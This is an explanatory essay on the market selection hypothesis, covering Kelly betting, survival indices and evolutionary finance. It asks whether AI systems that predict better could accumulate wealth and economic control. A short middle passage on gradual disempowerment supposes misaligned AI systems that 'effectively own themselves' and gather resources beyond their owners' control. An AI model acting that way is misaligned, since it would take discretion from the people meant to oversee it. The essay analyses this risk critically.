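# Market selection and AI: will agents that predict better accumulate economic control?

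## What market selection is and what economic control means

Market selection is the idea that trading moves wealth from people who forecast badly to people who forecast well. The market selection hypothesis is the stronger claim that this continues until the traders with the most accurate beliefs hold nearly all the wealth and prices match their beliefs. Economists first used the idea to defend theories that assume rational firms and investors. People now also apply it to AI. If the traders who predict best end up with the money, and AI systems come to predict better than people, then AI systems might end up with the money and whatever power it brings.

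Suppose, for example, that it rains on 70% of days. One person estimates a 70% chance of rain each day, and another estimates 50%. Every day the first person buys a contract from the second for 60 cents that pays one dollar if it rains. The buyer loses the full 60 cents on the 30% of days that stay dry, but gains ten cents a day on average. Over a few years, money moves from the worse forecaster to the better one, leaving the worse forecaster with less and less to bet.

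### From firms to traders

The argument began with firms. After the Second World War, critics of textbook economics objected that managers had neither the information nor the tools to work out which decisions would maximise profit. The economist Armen Alchian agreed, but tried to show that much of the theory still held. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), Alchian had come to see uncertainty as fundamental while doing military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation.

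*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that "maximise profits" is not a usable instruction under uncertainty. Each action has a spread of possible results, and the spreads overlap, so a manager may have to choose between a higher average with a wide spread and a lower average with a narrow one, neither of which is "the maximum". Firms stay in business if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers were thinking. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of the roads. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict which road will still carry traffic, without knowing how the travellers chose. If the petrol were on another road, different travellers would get through, even though none of them had changed course.

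Alchian acknowledged that this proves little. A surviving firm only has to beat its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. It may also have been lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are tied again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years, with the same side ahead the whole time. Because this can happen by chance, a long record of success is little evidence of skill unless one knows how many players started.

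Enke (1951), whose criticism Alchian had acknowledged, went further in *On maximizing profits*. Enke thought that where firms really compete, the survivors will be those that come close to the best possible position through luck or skill, so economists can make predictions as if every firm knew how to maximise its profits. In the best-known version of the argument, Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that a business that happens to act like a rational maximiser prospers and gains resources to expand, while one that does not tends to lose resources and needs outside money to keep going. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if natural selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should model the selection instead of assuming its outcome.

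That need for outside money connects firms to investors. A badly run company can last as long as somebody will fund it. Lawrence Blume and David Easley point out in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that when some investors have mistaken expectations, which firms survive depends on which investors do. The two Cornell University economists have done much of the formal work on market selection.

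Paul Cootner stated the market selection argument for investors in 1964. Any group that forecast stock prices consistently better than average, Cootner wrote, would "accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", and so would bring prices closer to true values. This combines two claims, that more accurate forecasters become wealthier and that wealthier investors have more influence on prices.

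*The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices* (Fama, 1965) describes "superior analysts" who can consistently predict new information and judge how it affects a company's value. When a share price starts to rise above that value, they sell, and if there are enough of them, they may stop a bubble before it forms. Fama thought their resources probably mattered more than their number, and that one well-informed, well-funded specialist per security might be enough. Their success makes the same research useless to the average investor, because prices are already good estimates of value. The superior analysts can still go on earning more than the market, because new information keeps arriving. Investors can recognise them only afterwards, by gains that consistently beat the market over many periods.

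Blume and Easley (2008) recount in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that they began to think about these arguments in 1981 and coined the name "market selection hypothesis". The word "selection" is an analogy with biology, which they warn against taking too far because markets have no obvious counterpart to genes or species. Their accounts of who deserves credit for the hypothesis vary. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) called the common attribution to Friedman incorrect, but their dictionary entry of the following year lists him alongside Fama and Cootner.

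The 2006 paper also distinguishes selection from two other processes that can make prices accurate. Errors in different traders' beliefs can cancel out, and traders can learn from prices what others know. Neither process requires wealth to change hands, so accurate prices do not prove that selection has taken place.

### The basic terms

In this literature, a forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and a trader is more accurate the closer those probabilities are to the true ones. This differs from correctly predicting which outcome will happen, as the rain example shows.

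The rain contract is an Arrow security, which pays one unit if a named event happens and nothing otherwise. Few real assets are this simple, but theorists like Arrow securities because other assets can be broken down into them. For example, a share that will be worth 10 in a boom and 4 in a slump is equivalent to ten contracts on "boom" and four on "slump". In a complete market, traders can bet on every possible event. Real markets are incomplete. Most people, for instance, cannot buy a contract that pays out if their own profession declines.

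A trader's wealth share is its wealth divided by the wealth of all traders in the market. A trader can grow richer while its share falls. If its wealth doubles while the market's total wealth grows tenfold, its share falls to a fifth of what it was. A trader vanishes if its share goes to zero in the long run, survives if it does not, and dominates if its share goes to one. Survival is a weak condition, and Blume and Easley, who define these terms by what traders consume, identify a kind of survivor that consumes a sizeable share infinitely often, but so rarely that the fraction of time it does so goes to zero. All these definitions describe where wealth ends up after an unlimited time and don't specify how long it takes to get there.

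Two other traits affect what happens to a trader's money. The discount factor is a number below one that measures patience, and a higher one means more saving. In the simplest standard model, a trader with a discount factor of 0.95 spends 5% of its wealth each period and reinvests the other 95%. Risk aversion is how much expected return a trader gives up to avoid uncertainty. Someone who prefers a certain $45 to an even chance of $100 or nothing gives up $5 of expected return. An accurate forecaster may not get rich from its accuracy if it spends heavily or bets very little.

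### Four meanings of economic control

Economic control is the power to decide how resources are used, whether or not one legally owns them. People who worry about AI and wealth can mean at least four things by the term.

The simplest form of economic control is legal ownership, where a person or company is named on the account or share register. The owner has a claim to the benefits and usually some decision rights over the asset.

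Someone other than the owner can decide how assets are used. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, treated ownership as having interests in an enterprise and control as having powers over it. A child, for example, may own a business that a guardian runs. The Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight major American railroads through a chain of holding companies, each owning a controlling stake in the next. They had invested less than twenty million dollars, while the railroads had combined assets of over two billion. Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle made the separation famous in a 1932 book. Later historians challenged how far it described American companies. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, grant that the pattern varied a good deal but still regard the separation as an appropriate reference point.

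Means also distinguished control from management, the actual running of a company, and held that control in practice lies with whoever can choose the board of directors. The distinction applies well to AI systems. A system that places every order for a fund is managing the fund's money, but people still have control if they can review its decisions and replace it. If they formally keep that power but can no longer use it because the system is too fast or too hard to follow, discretion has passed to the system, although ownership has not changed.

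A trader can also influence prices. When one trader's demand is very large relative to everyone else's, prices mostly reflect that trader's beliefs. Companies and lenders look at prices when they decide what to build and whom to fund, so a large trader affects the use of resources it neither owns nor manages, even if it doesn't intend to.

Political influence bought with wealth is the broadest of the four forms of control. Lobbying and campaign money can change taxes and regulation, which can produce more wealth. They can also change the rules behind the other three forms, including the law on who or what may own property.

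### The chain of claims behind the worry about AI

The fear that AI systems will come to run the economy because they predict better rests on five claims:

1. AI systems forecast better than the people and institutions they trade against.
2. Better forecasts earn wealth.
3. The gain is fast enough to matter.
4. The AI, rather than its owner, commands the wealth.
5. Wealth brings control.

Each link can be disputed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people might lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster investment decisions and predict market trends more effectively. But forecasting well in general is easier than forecasting better than a market price, which already reflects much of what other traders know.

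The market selection hypothesis is mainly the claim that better forecasts earn wealth. Its theorists say that it holds in some economies and fails in others. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, name incomplete markets as one of the conditions under which it can fail. Even where it holds, the result concerns an unlimited future, so the transfer of wealth could take ten years or ten thousand. Over the longer span, luck and taxes could easily outweigh a small edge in forecasting, and rivals could copy it.

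The sharpest disagreement is over who controls the money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says it is hard to see how the leaders of states and of the top AI companies could lose power unless AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers did not want. It does accept the danger that power will become concentrated among a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. On that view, the earlier claims could all be true, and the result would be a very unequal society still run by humans.

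Wealth does not always bring control. Most of the people whose money was in Means's railroads had no say in how they were run. Governments can also tax wealth or restrict what it can do, though Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power can shape the policies meant to contain it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including theirs, and observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI.

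The whole chain is less likely to be true than any one of its claims. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about 33%. But the feared outcome could also happen in other ways. Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument rests mainly on AI replacing human labour, so that workers no longer earn wages, and that could happen even if no AI system ever beat the market.

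## The case that wealth flows to accurate forecasters

### A market with two outcomes

Blume and Easley introduce their theorems with a very small market. Each day it either rains or stays dry, independently of the day before. Traders can buy two Arrow securities, one that pays if it rains tomorrow and one that pays if it doesn't. Each trader has a belief about the chance of rain and never revises it. All traders have the same discount factor. They also have logarithmic utility, which means doubling a trader's consumption adds the same satisfaction whether the trader is rich or poor.

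Traders like this consume a fixed fraction of their wealth each day and invest the rest in proportion to the probability they assign to each outcome. A trader who thinks rain has a 60% chance puts 60% of the invested money on rain and 40% on dry weather.

Prices don't affect this split. Suppose a trader puts a fraction *a* of its savings on rain at a price of *q*. If it rains, each dollar saved turns into *a*/*q* dollars. The logarithm of *a*/*q* is log *a* minus log *q*, and the trader can't change *q*. It can only choose *a*, and 0.6 × log *a* + 0.4 × log(1 − *a*) is largest when *a* = 0.6.

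Traders' bets go into a pool, as at a racetrack, and those who bet on the correct outcome share it. The price of the rain contract is therefore the fraction of the pool bet on rain. Each trader divides its money according to its own probabilities, so this price is the average of the traders' probabilities of rain, weighted by their shares of the wealth.

Now suppose that the true chance of rain is 0.6. Trader A believes it is 0.6, trader B believes it is 0.5, and each invests $100. Together they put $110 on rain and $90 on dry weather, so the rain contract costs 55 cents and the dry contract 45 cents. If it rains, A collects $109.09 and B collects $90.91. If it stays dry, A collects $88.89 and B collects $111.11.

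The ratio of A's wealth to B's is multiplied by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) in the first case and by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) in the second. Each factor is the probability A gave to what happened divided by the probability B gave. The price cancels out because both traders paid the same one. The same rule applies to each day's weather, however much wealth the two traders have.

Because the factors multiply, it is easier to add up their logarithms. The average daily change in the log of the wealth ratio is

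0.6 × log(1.2) + 0.4 × log(0.8) ≈ 0.020.

Over 100 days, 60 of them rainy, this adds up to about 2.0, which corresponds to a wealth ratio of about 7.5 to 1. A then holds 88% of the wealth, and the price of the rain contract has risen from 55 cents to almost 59.

A's lead after 100 days depends a good deal on luck. With 55 days of rain instead of 60, the two traders would be about level, and with 65 days A would be ahead by 57 to 1. B has about an 18% chance of being richer at that point. But A's expected lead, measured in logarithms, grows in proportion to the number of days, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. So if they trade for long enough, A's share of the wealth approaches one.

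### The market as a Bayesian learner

Suppose a statistician knows that the daily chance of rain is either 0.6 or 0.5 and initially considers both equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the outcome's probabilities under each. The statistician therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.5 after a rainy day and by 0.4/0.5 after a dry one.

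The two traders' wealth changed in the same way. After 60 days of rain out of 100, the statistician would be 88% sure that the chance of rain is 0.6, and would forecast an almost 59% probability of rain. The statistician's confidence in each hypothesis equals the wealth share of the trader who believes it, and the forecast equals the market price. Although none of the traders has learned anything, Blume and Easley conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner".

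The traders' starting wealth corresponds to the statistician's initial beliefs. If A had started with 1% of the wealth instead of half, the price would have begun close to B's forecast. A would still have overtaken B eventually, but would typically have needed about 230 days to match B's wealth.

Selection can only favor beliefs that traders already hold, just as a statistician who considers only two hypotheses will never arrive at a third, however much evidence there is. If every trader is wrong, the market ends up with the belief closest to the truth. An AI system could therefore win in such a market without knowing the true probabilities, as long as its beliefs were closer to them than everyone else's.

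### Relative entropy and the survival index

The right measure of "closest" is relative entropy. To calculate it, take each possible outcome, divide its true probability by the probability the trader gave it, take the logarithm, and average the results using the true probabilities:

relative entropy = Σ (true probability) × log(true probability / believed probability).

A trader's relative entropy is zero when the trader's beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. A's is zero and B's is 0.020, which equals the daily drift in the log of their wealth ratio. For any two log-utility traders with the same discount factor, this drift is the difference between their relative entropies.

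Relative entropy can rank traders differently from the number of percentage points each is off by. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and one trader puts it at 5% and another at 0.01%. The first is off by four percentage points and the second by less than one, but the second has the higher relative entropy (0.036 against 0.025) and so loses to the first. A trader who all but rules out a rare event bets almost nothing on it and suffers a huge loss when it happens. A trader who gave the event no chance at all would lose everything the first time it happened.

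Selection can even make prices less accurate. Suppose again that the chance of rain is 0.6, but that one trader believes it is 0.5 and the other 0.7. If they start with equal wealth, their errors cancel out and the rain contract costs 60 cents. But the trader who believes 0.5 is slightly more accurate, with a relative entropy of 0.0201 compared with 0.0226, so that trader eventually holds all the wealth and the price falls to 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* raises this as a general problem with models of market selection, because a market that selects its most accurate trader loses any accuracy it had gained from traders' opposite biases.

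To compare traders who also differ in patience, Blume and Easley define a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy.

A trader whose index is lower than another trader's vanishes with probability one. If all traders have the same discount factor, the first term is the same for everyone, so their indices differ only because of the accuracy of their beliefs. When discount factors differ, a patient trader with less accurate beliefs can have the highest index.

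The theorem needs the following conditions:

- Markets are complete.
- Total resources always stay between a fixed ceiling and a fixed floor above zero.
- There is a finite number of traders, who live forever and maximise their expected discounted utility as they see it. Their utility functions can differ, but each trader must dislike risk and must value an extra unit of consumption without limit as its consumption approaches zero.
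- No trader gives a zero probability to anything that could happen.

In this simple version, each day's outcome is also independent of the last and has fixed probabilities, but similar results hold without these assumptions. If rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, for instance, the index averages the relative entropy of the trader's forecasts after rainy days and after dry ones, weighting each by how common that kind of day is. Traders who learn need more careful treatment because their errors shrink over time.

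Sandroni (2000) proved the central result in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions*. Among traders who have the same discount factor and choose how much to save, those who make accurate predictions prosper most, and inaccurate ones are driven out of the market. If some traders have correct expectations, then everyone who survives has correct expectations in the long run. The paper uses a standard model of the stock market, in which long-lived assets pay dividends that traders consume.

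Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, showed that the result doesn't depend on the details of that market. They studied Pareto-optimal allocations, in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In any such allocation, if resources are bounded, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. Trading in complete markets always leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation, so the theorem covers all complete markets with bounded resources, but not incomplete ones.

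If one trader has the highest survival index and total resources are constant, prices converge to that trader's beliefs. If several traders are tied for the highest index, prices may never settle. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.5, and two equally patient log-utility traders believe it is 0.4 and 0.6. They are equally wrong, so their wealth ratio has no drift and wanders at random. Each will at some point hold almost all the wealth, lose it, and later win it back, so the price of a contract that pays $1 if it rains will swing between 40 and 60 cents forever. Blume and Easley find that a trader tied for the highest index can still vanish when discount factors differ and there are at least four possible outcomes.

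A trader's wealth in these models includes the present value of all its future income, so a trader who vanishes has bet away its savings and everything it will ever earn. That is much worse than an ordinary run of bad investments, and the theorem depends on traders being able to sell claims to their future income.

### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The survival index doesn't include risk aversion. A cautious trader with wrong beliefs makes smaller bets than a reckless one, so it loses less over any given period, but under the theorem's conditions it still eventually loses everything.

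The reason comes from how traders share out consumption when they can bet on anything. Marginal utility is the extra satisfaction that a trader gets from one more unit of consumption. Suppose A and B have the same discount factor and consider some particular sequence of rainy and dry days. If one of them valued extra consumption after that sequence more than the other did, taking into account how likely each thought it was, they could both gain by trading. Once they have made all such trades, B's marginal utility divided by A's equals

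a constant × (probability A gave to the sequence / probability B gave to it).

This side of the equation contains no utility function, so after 60 days of rain out of 100, the ratio of probabilities is 7.5 regardless of A's and B's attitudes to risk.

The traders' attitudes to risk only determine how a ratio of 7.5 translates into consumption. With log utility, marginal utility is one divided by consumption, so if the traders began with equal consumption, A now consumes 7.5 times as much as B. Economists commonly measure risk aversion with a coefficient that equals one for log utility. If both traders have a coefficient of two, marginal utility is one divided by consumption squared, and A consumes only about 2.7 times as much as B. With a coefficient of four, A consumes about 1.7 times as much. But the ratio of probabilities grows without limit, and so do its square root and fourth root.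 B's consumption relative to A's therefore still falls toward zero, but more slowly when the traders are more risk averse.

The last step of the argument depends on total resources being bounded. B's marginal utility could grow relative to A's either because B was getting poorer or because A was getting so rich that extra consumption added almost nothing to its utility. A ceiling on total resources limits how rich A can get, so the second explanation can't hold indefinitely and B's consumption must go to zero. An economy that keeps growing has no such ceiling, so attitudes to risk can matter again.

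Blume and Easley also give an intuitive argument. Someone who is certain that the chance of rain is 0.5 is also certain that, over an infinite future, it will rain on half of all days. They would trade away everything they own in futures where it rains on 60% of days, because they think those futures are impossible. Someone who believes the chance is 0.6 would take the other side of that trade. If the chance really is 0.6, it will rain on 60% of days, and the first person will be left with nothing.

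### The Kelly rule

The log-utility traders divide their bets in proportion to probability because of their preferences. A gambler who only cared about getting rich might do the same for a different reason. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before the public hears them. The teams are equally matched, so the gambler can bet at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything on each game and will double the money every time.

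Suppose instead that the wire is right only 60% of the time. Betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth. After ten bets, the average is about six times the starting amount, but the gambler has a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times that amount and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. A gambler who keeps betting everything is certain to lose it all eventually.

Kelly's gambler bets a fixed fraction *f* of its money each time. A win multiplies the money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so over many bets the average growth rate is

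0.6 × log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × log(1 − *f*).

The growth rate is highest when *f* is 0.2, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. It is then about 0.020 per bet, the same as the drift between traders A and B, because even odds are the prices B would set. Betting 20% on a win and keeping the other 80% is also equivalent to putting 60% on a win and 40% on a loss, because at even odds, putting 40% on each side returns 80% whatever the outcome.

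More generally, if the track doesn't take a cut, the Kelly rule says to divide one's money across the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Kelly noted that the gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets". The odds affect how fast the money grows, but not how to divide it. If the track does take a cut, the gambler should usually keep some money back, and the best set of bets may include some that lose money on average.

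The logarithm comes in because returns multiply when the gambler reinvests them, not because of how much the gambler values money. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the law of large numbers applies, and the average log return over many bets approaches its expected value. Kelly notes that the rule would be wrong for a gambler whose wife allows a bet of one dollar a week and no reinvestment. Winnings would then simply add up, and the gambler should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected payout.

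This is why expected log growth, rather than expected return, decides who survives when traders reinvest their winnings. A trader can have accurate beliefs, make only bets that are profitable on average, and still go broke by betting too much. In the 60% example, a gambler who stakes half of their money each time gains 10% per bet on average, yet their wealth goes to zero with probability one. Staking any fixed fraction above about 39% leads to ruin. An AI system that forecast perfectly but tried to maximise its expected wealth would be in the same position.

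Kelly proved only that the rule beats any other fixed way of dividing the money. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, compared it with every strategy, including those that change the bets in response to past results. No strategy can keep growing faster than the one that maximises expected log wealth. The ratio of another strategy's wealth to the log-optimal strategy's wealth converges to a finite number that is on average no more than one, and is zero if the other strategy doesn't eventually become close to the log-optimal one. Breiman also showed that, under a mild technical condition, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach a very large target. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988) extended the case for maximising log growth from independent repeated bets to markets in which returns can follow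 any pattern, provided the investor uses all currently available information.

Breiman's gambler bets against an "infinitely wealthy friend" who matches every bet. In a market, the other side can run out of money, and the odds change as it loses. When A and B have equal wealth, A's share grows by about 0.5% a day on average and B's shrinks by about 1.5%, in log terms. By the time A has 88% of the wealth, the price is so close to A's belief that A's share grows by only 0.03% a day, while B's shrinks by about 2%. The ratio of A's wealth to B's therefore keeps growing at about 2% a day, even though A's share has almost stopped growing.

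### From beliefs to investment rules

The theorems so far assume traders who maximise expected utility. Other researchers study which investment rules win, regardless of why anyone follows them. This approach suits AI systems because we can observe how a trading program divides its money without deciding whether it has beliefs or preferences.

In a 1992 paper, Blume and Easley were the first to apply the Kelly rule to a market where traders' own bets set the prices. They showed that if exactly one trader's rule always gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader ends up with all the wealth. A trader who divides its investments in proportion to the true probabilities, and saves at least as much as anyone else, has the highest possible growth rate.

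But they also found that accurate beliefs are not enough if nobody follows this rule. Suppose that all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, and that the chance of rain is 0.6. A log-utility trader who thinks the chance is 0.58 holds nearly all the wealth, so the rain contract costs about 58 cents. A second trader knows that the chance is 0.6 but is less risk-averse, with a risk-aversion coefficient of one third. Rain looks cheap to this trader, who bets about 64% of its money on it. The log-utility trader bets 58%, which is closer to 60%, so the better forecaster's share of wealth shrinks over time.

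Sandroni reached a different conclusion because those traders also choose how much to save. In this example, the better forecaster would see a profitable bet and save more to take advantage of it. With equal discount factors, the extra saving would more than make up for its overly bold bets. Whether accuracy alone is enough thus depends on whether traders adjust their saving to the opportunities they see, which has little to do with forecasting.

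*An Evolutionary Portfolio Theory* (Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, 2001) proposed judging investment strategies by the share of wealth they eventually win. *Market Selection of Financial Trading Strategies* (Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, 2002) studied "simple" rules, which don't respond to current prices, in markets for ordinary assets. It found that only one such rule survives and that investors who follow it gather all the wealth in the long run, whether markets are complete or incomplete.

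For shares that pay dividends, the winning rule is to divide one's money in proportion to the dividends each company is expected to pay. If one company pays on average 70% of all dividends and another pays 30%, the investor puts 70% of its invested money into the first and 30% into the second. Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2006) showed in *Evolutionary stable stock markets* that this is the only evolutionarily stable rule. Once everyone uses it, no newcomer with a small amount of money can gain wealth share by using a different rule. If everyone uses any other single rule, some newcomer with a small amount of money can gain wealth share by departing from it.

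The 2006 paper finds that the best rule may fail to gain a foothold in a badly priced market, while a small variation on the existing rule succeeds. A series of small improvements can then lead to the best rule. Selection needs new strategies, because if all investors use the same bad rule, no wealth moves between them and the market does not change.

That paper shows stability only against newcomers who start with little wealth. In *Globally Evolutionarily Stable Portfolio Rules*, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé considered investors who keep a fixed percentage of their wealth in each asset. They found a single rule, again related to Kelly's, that survives from any starting distribution of wealth.

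Chen (2024), in *Evolutionary Finance*, reviews the results for assets that last one period and then pay out. An investor who divides its money in proportion to each asset's expected share of the total payoff keeps its wealth share above some positive level forever, even if other investors copy each other, follow rules of thumb or react to everything that has happened in the market. Among strategies that respond only to outside events and not to rivals' past actions, any other strategy with the same guarantee must eventually converge to this one. If outcomes are independent and investors divide their money in fixed percentages, only the investor who follows this rule survives.

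These results don't rely on assumptions about utility or complete markets, but they do require the investor to know the true expected payoffs, which is the hard part in practice. They also require everyone to reinvest the same fraction of their wealth. Evstigneev and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, because investors who consumed less would otherwise have an advantage unrelated to how well they chose their investments.

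## The case that saving and risk-taking can outweigh accuracy

### Patience

A patient trader can beat a more accurate one. In the earlier rain example, trader A correctly puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and trader B puts it at 0.5. If A has a discount factor of 0.95 and B has 0.98, A spends 5% of its wealth each day and B spends only 2%.

B's extra saving adds log(0.98/0.95) ≈ 0.031 a day to the log of the ratio of B's wealth to A's. B's worse forecasts subtract 0.020 a day on average, so B has a net gain of about 0.011 a day. After 100 days, 60 of them rainy, B has about three times as much money as A. When they were equally patient, A finished with 7.5 times as much as B. The price of the rain contract starts at about 55 cents and drifts down towards 50 cents, although its correct value is 60 cents. Blume and Easley note that prices in such a market can stay wrong in the long run even though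 one trader had the right beliefs.

B would still win with an even worse forecast, such as a 48% chance of rain. To beat the original B, A would have to cut its spending to less than about 4% a day.

A makes no mistake in consuming early, since that is what it prefers, but its share of the wealth still goes to zero. An AI agent that reinvested almost everything it earned could likewise grow its wealth faster than people who forecast better.

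### Growth

In an economy that keeps growing, the survival index needs an extra term for attitudes to risk. For traders whose risk aversion coefficient is the same at every level of wealth, Blume and Easley's survey gives this formula:

growth-adjusted survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy + (1 − risk aversion) × growth rate.

The growth rate here is the average change per period in the logarithm of total resources. Suppose it is 0.02 and A and B both have a discount factor of 0.95. B has log utility, so its risk aversion is one and its growth term is zero. A's risk aversion is three, so its growth term is −0.04. A's index is then about −0.091 and B's about −0.071, so B takes over despite its worse forecasts. If resources grew by less than about 1% per period, A would win.

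Blume and Easley point out that "risk aversion" is a misleading name for the coefficient here, because the same term would appear if nothing were uncertain. The coefficient also measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a trader gets richer. When a trader's consumption doubles, the value of an extra unit falls to a half for B and to an eighth for A. In a growing economy, traders expect to be richer later, so A is keener than B to spend now and saves less. In a shrinking economy, the trader with the higher coefficient has the advantage. If everyone has the same coefficient, growth affects every index equally and doesn't change how they compare.

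### Overcautious traders and the prices that pessimists leave behind

A mistaken trader can end up wealthier than an accurate one, even if both have the same attitude to risk and neither can adjust its saving. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) models a market with a riskless bond and one stock, which pays a single dividend on a final date. Two traders each start with half the stock and consume nothing until that date. One knows the dividend's average growth rate, and the other is mistaken about it.

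If both traders have log utility (a risk aversion coefficient, γ, of 1), the accurate one always wins because it holds the Kelly portfolio. If γ is higher, the winner depends on the size and direction of the other trader's error. Let η be that trader's error about the growth rate, divided by the variance of growth. The inaccurate trader wins if it is optimistic and η is between zero and 2(γ − 1). It loses if η is above that range or if it is pessimistic, which makes η negative.

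The optimist's mistake can be very large. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the dividend grows at 12% per period with a volatility of 18%, and γ is 5. The optimist then ends up with nearly all the wealth as long as it overestimates growth by less than about 26 percentage points. It could, for example, expect growth of 25% instead of 12%.

The optimist wins because the accurate trader is too cautious. When the accurate trader holds almost all the wealth, the stock must be cheap enough that this trader will own nearly all of it. At that price, an investor following the Kelly rule would borrow to put five times their own wealth into the stock. The accurate trader, with a risk aversion of 5, doesn't borrow. The optimist overestimates the stock's return, so it borrows and gets closer to the Kelly portfolio. A far more optimistic trader would borrow too much and lose.

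The same paper shows that a trader can keep moving prices after losing almost everything. In another of its examples, two traders have log utility. One accurately expects the dividend to grow by 12% per period, while the other expects it to shrink by about 1%. The economy lasts 400 periods, and by period 100 the accurate trader almost certainly holds nearly all the wealth. Yet over a wide range of outcomes the stock's volatility is about 90%, compared with 18% if either trader were alone in the market.

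The pessimist has this effect because it spends its remaining money on contracts that pay only in a disaster. Total consumption would be very low in a disaster, so it takes little money to change the prices of these contracts. Those prices also strongly affect the value of the stock, because everyone values consumption most when there is little of it. When the time horizon is long, this pessimist influences prices for the first third of it, even though its share of the wealth shrinks exponentially. An agent with a very small share of the wealth can therefore still influence prices, which is one form of economic control.

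*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) dropped the restriction that traders consume only at the end. Both traders have the same utility function, and they spend and save throughout. The mistaken trader vanishes if either total resources stay within fixed bounds or relative risk aversion, the coefficient used above, never rises beyond some limit. A constant coefficient meets the second condition, so the optimist who won in the 2003 model loses once both traders can choose how much to save.

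If neither condition holds, the mistaken trader may survive. In one example, the economy grows, relative risk aversion rises without limit as traders get richer, and the mistaken trader's share of consumption approaches one half. As in the usual argument for selection, the ratio of the traders' marginal utilities grows without limit. But when traders are very risk-averse, a small difference in consumption makes a large difference in marginal utility. With relative risk aversion of 1,000, a 1% difference in consumption produces a ratio of about 21,000 to one. The ratio can therefore keep growing while the two traders consume almost the same amount.

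The later paper also separates survival from influence on prices. A vanishing trader can still affect prices if its small share of consumption fluctuates enough and the richer trader is risk averse enough. A trader can also survive without affecting prices. If relative risk aversion is bounded, though, a trader with diverging, less accurate beliefs loses both its wealth and its effect on prices. Kogan and colleagues explain the apparent conflict with the example of the pessimist by noting that the later paper allows spending along the way and uses a stricter definition of price impact.

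### Separating caution from willingness to wait

Standard utility functions use one number to set both risk aversion and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing someone is to shift consumption over time. If a person's elasticity is 1.5 and the return on saving rises by one percentage point, the person plans for consumption to grow about 1.5 percentage points faster. With standard utility, this elasticity always equals one divided by risk aversion, so anyone with a risk aversion of 5 must have an elasticity of 0.2.

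There is no obvious reason why people who dislike gambling should also be unwilling to wait. Epstein–Zin preferences, which economists often use to explain asset prices, allow the two traits to vary separately. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) asked which traders survive when they have identical Epstein–Zin preferences but different beliefs. He found that for "broad ranges of plausible parameterizations", less accurate traders either coexist with more accurate ones or take over.

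The analysis covers the case where one trader has almost no money left. The other trader then sets the prices and has to hold the whole market. If the poor trader's wealth grows faster than the rich trader's, the poor trader recovers. If this is true whichever of them is poor, both survive.

Three channels determine how fast the poor trader's wealth grows. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on Borovička's paper, derives a formula for each. Suppose that the poor trader overestimates the economy's growth rate by *e* and that the rich trader is accurate. Let γ be risk aversion, ψ the elasticity and σ² the variance of growth. The poor trader's advantage in average log wealth growth is then the sum of these terms:

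- Risk premium: *e*
- Volatility: −*e*/γ − *e*²/(2γ²σ²)
- Saving: (ψ − 1) × [*e* + *e*²/(2γσ²)]

The risk premium term is positive because an optimist puts more money into risky assets, which pay more on average. The volatility term is negative because large swings in wealth reduce its long-run growth, as with a gambler who bets too much. The saving term depends on the return the optimist expects, which is higher than what the accurate trader expects. A higher expected return makes saving more attractive, but it also lets the optimist save less and still expect to be rich later. If the elasticity is above one, the first effect is stronger and the optimist saves more than the accurate trader. If it is below one, the optimist saves less, and at exactly one they save equally.

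These formulas also show why accuracy wins with standard utility. If ψ equals 1/γ, most of the terms cancel and the sum is −*e*²/(2γσ²), which is negative for a mistake in either direction. Higher risk aversion stops the optimist from betting too much, but it also lowers the elasticity, so the optimist saves less.

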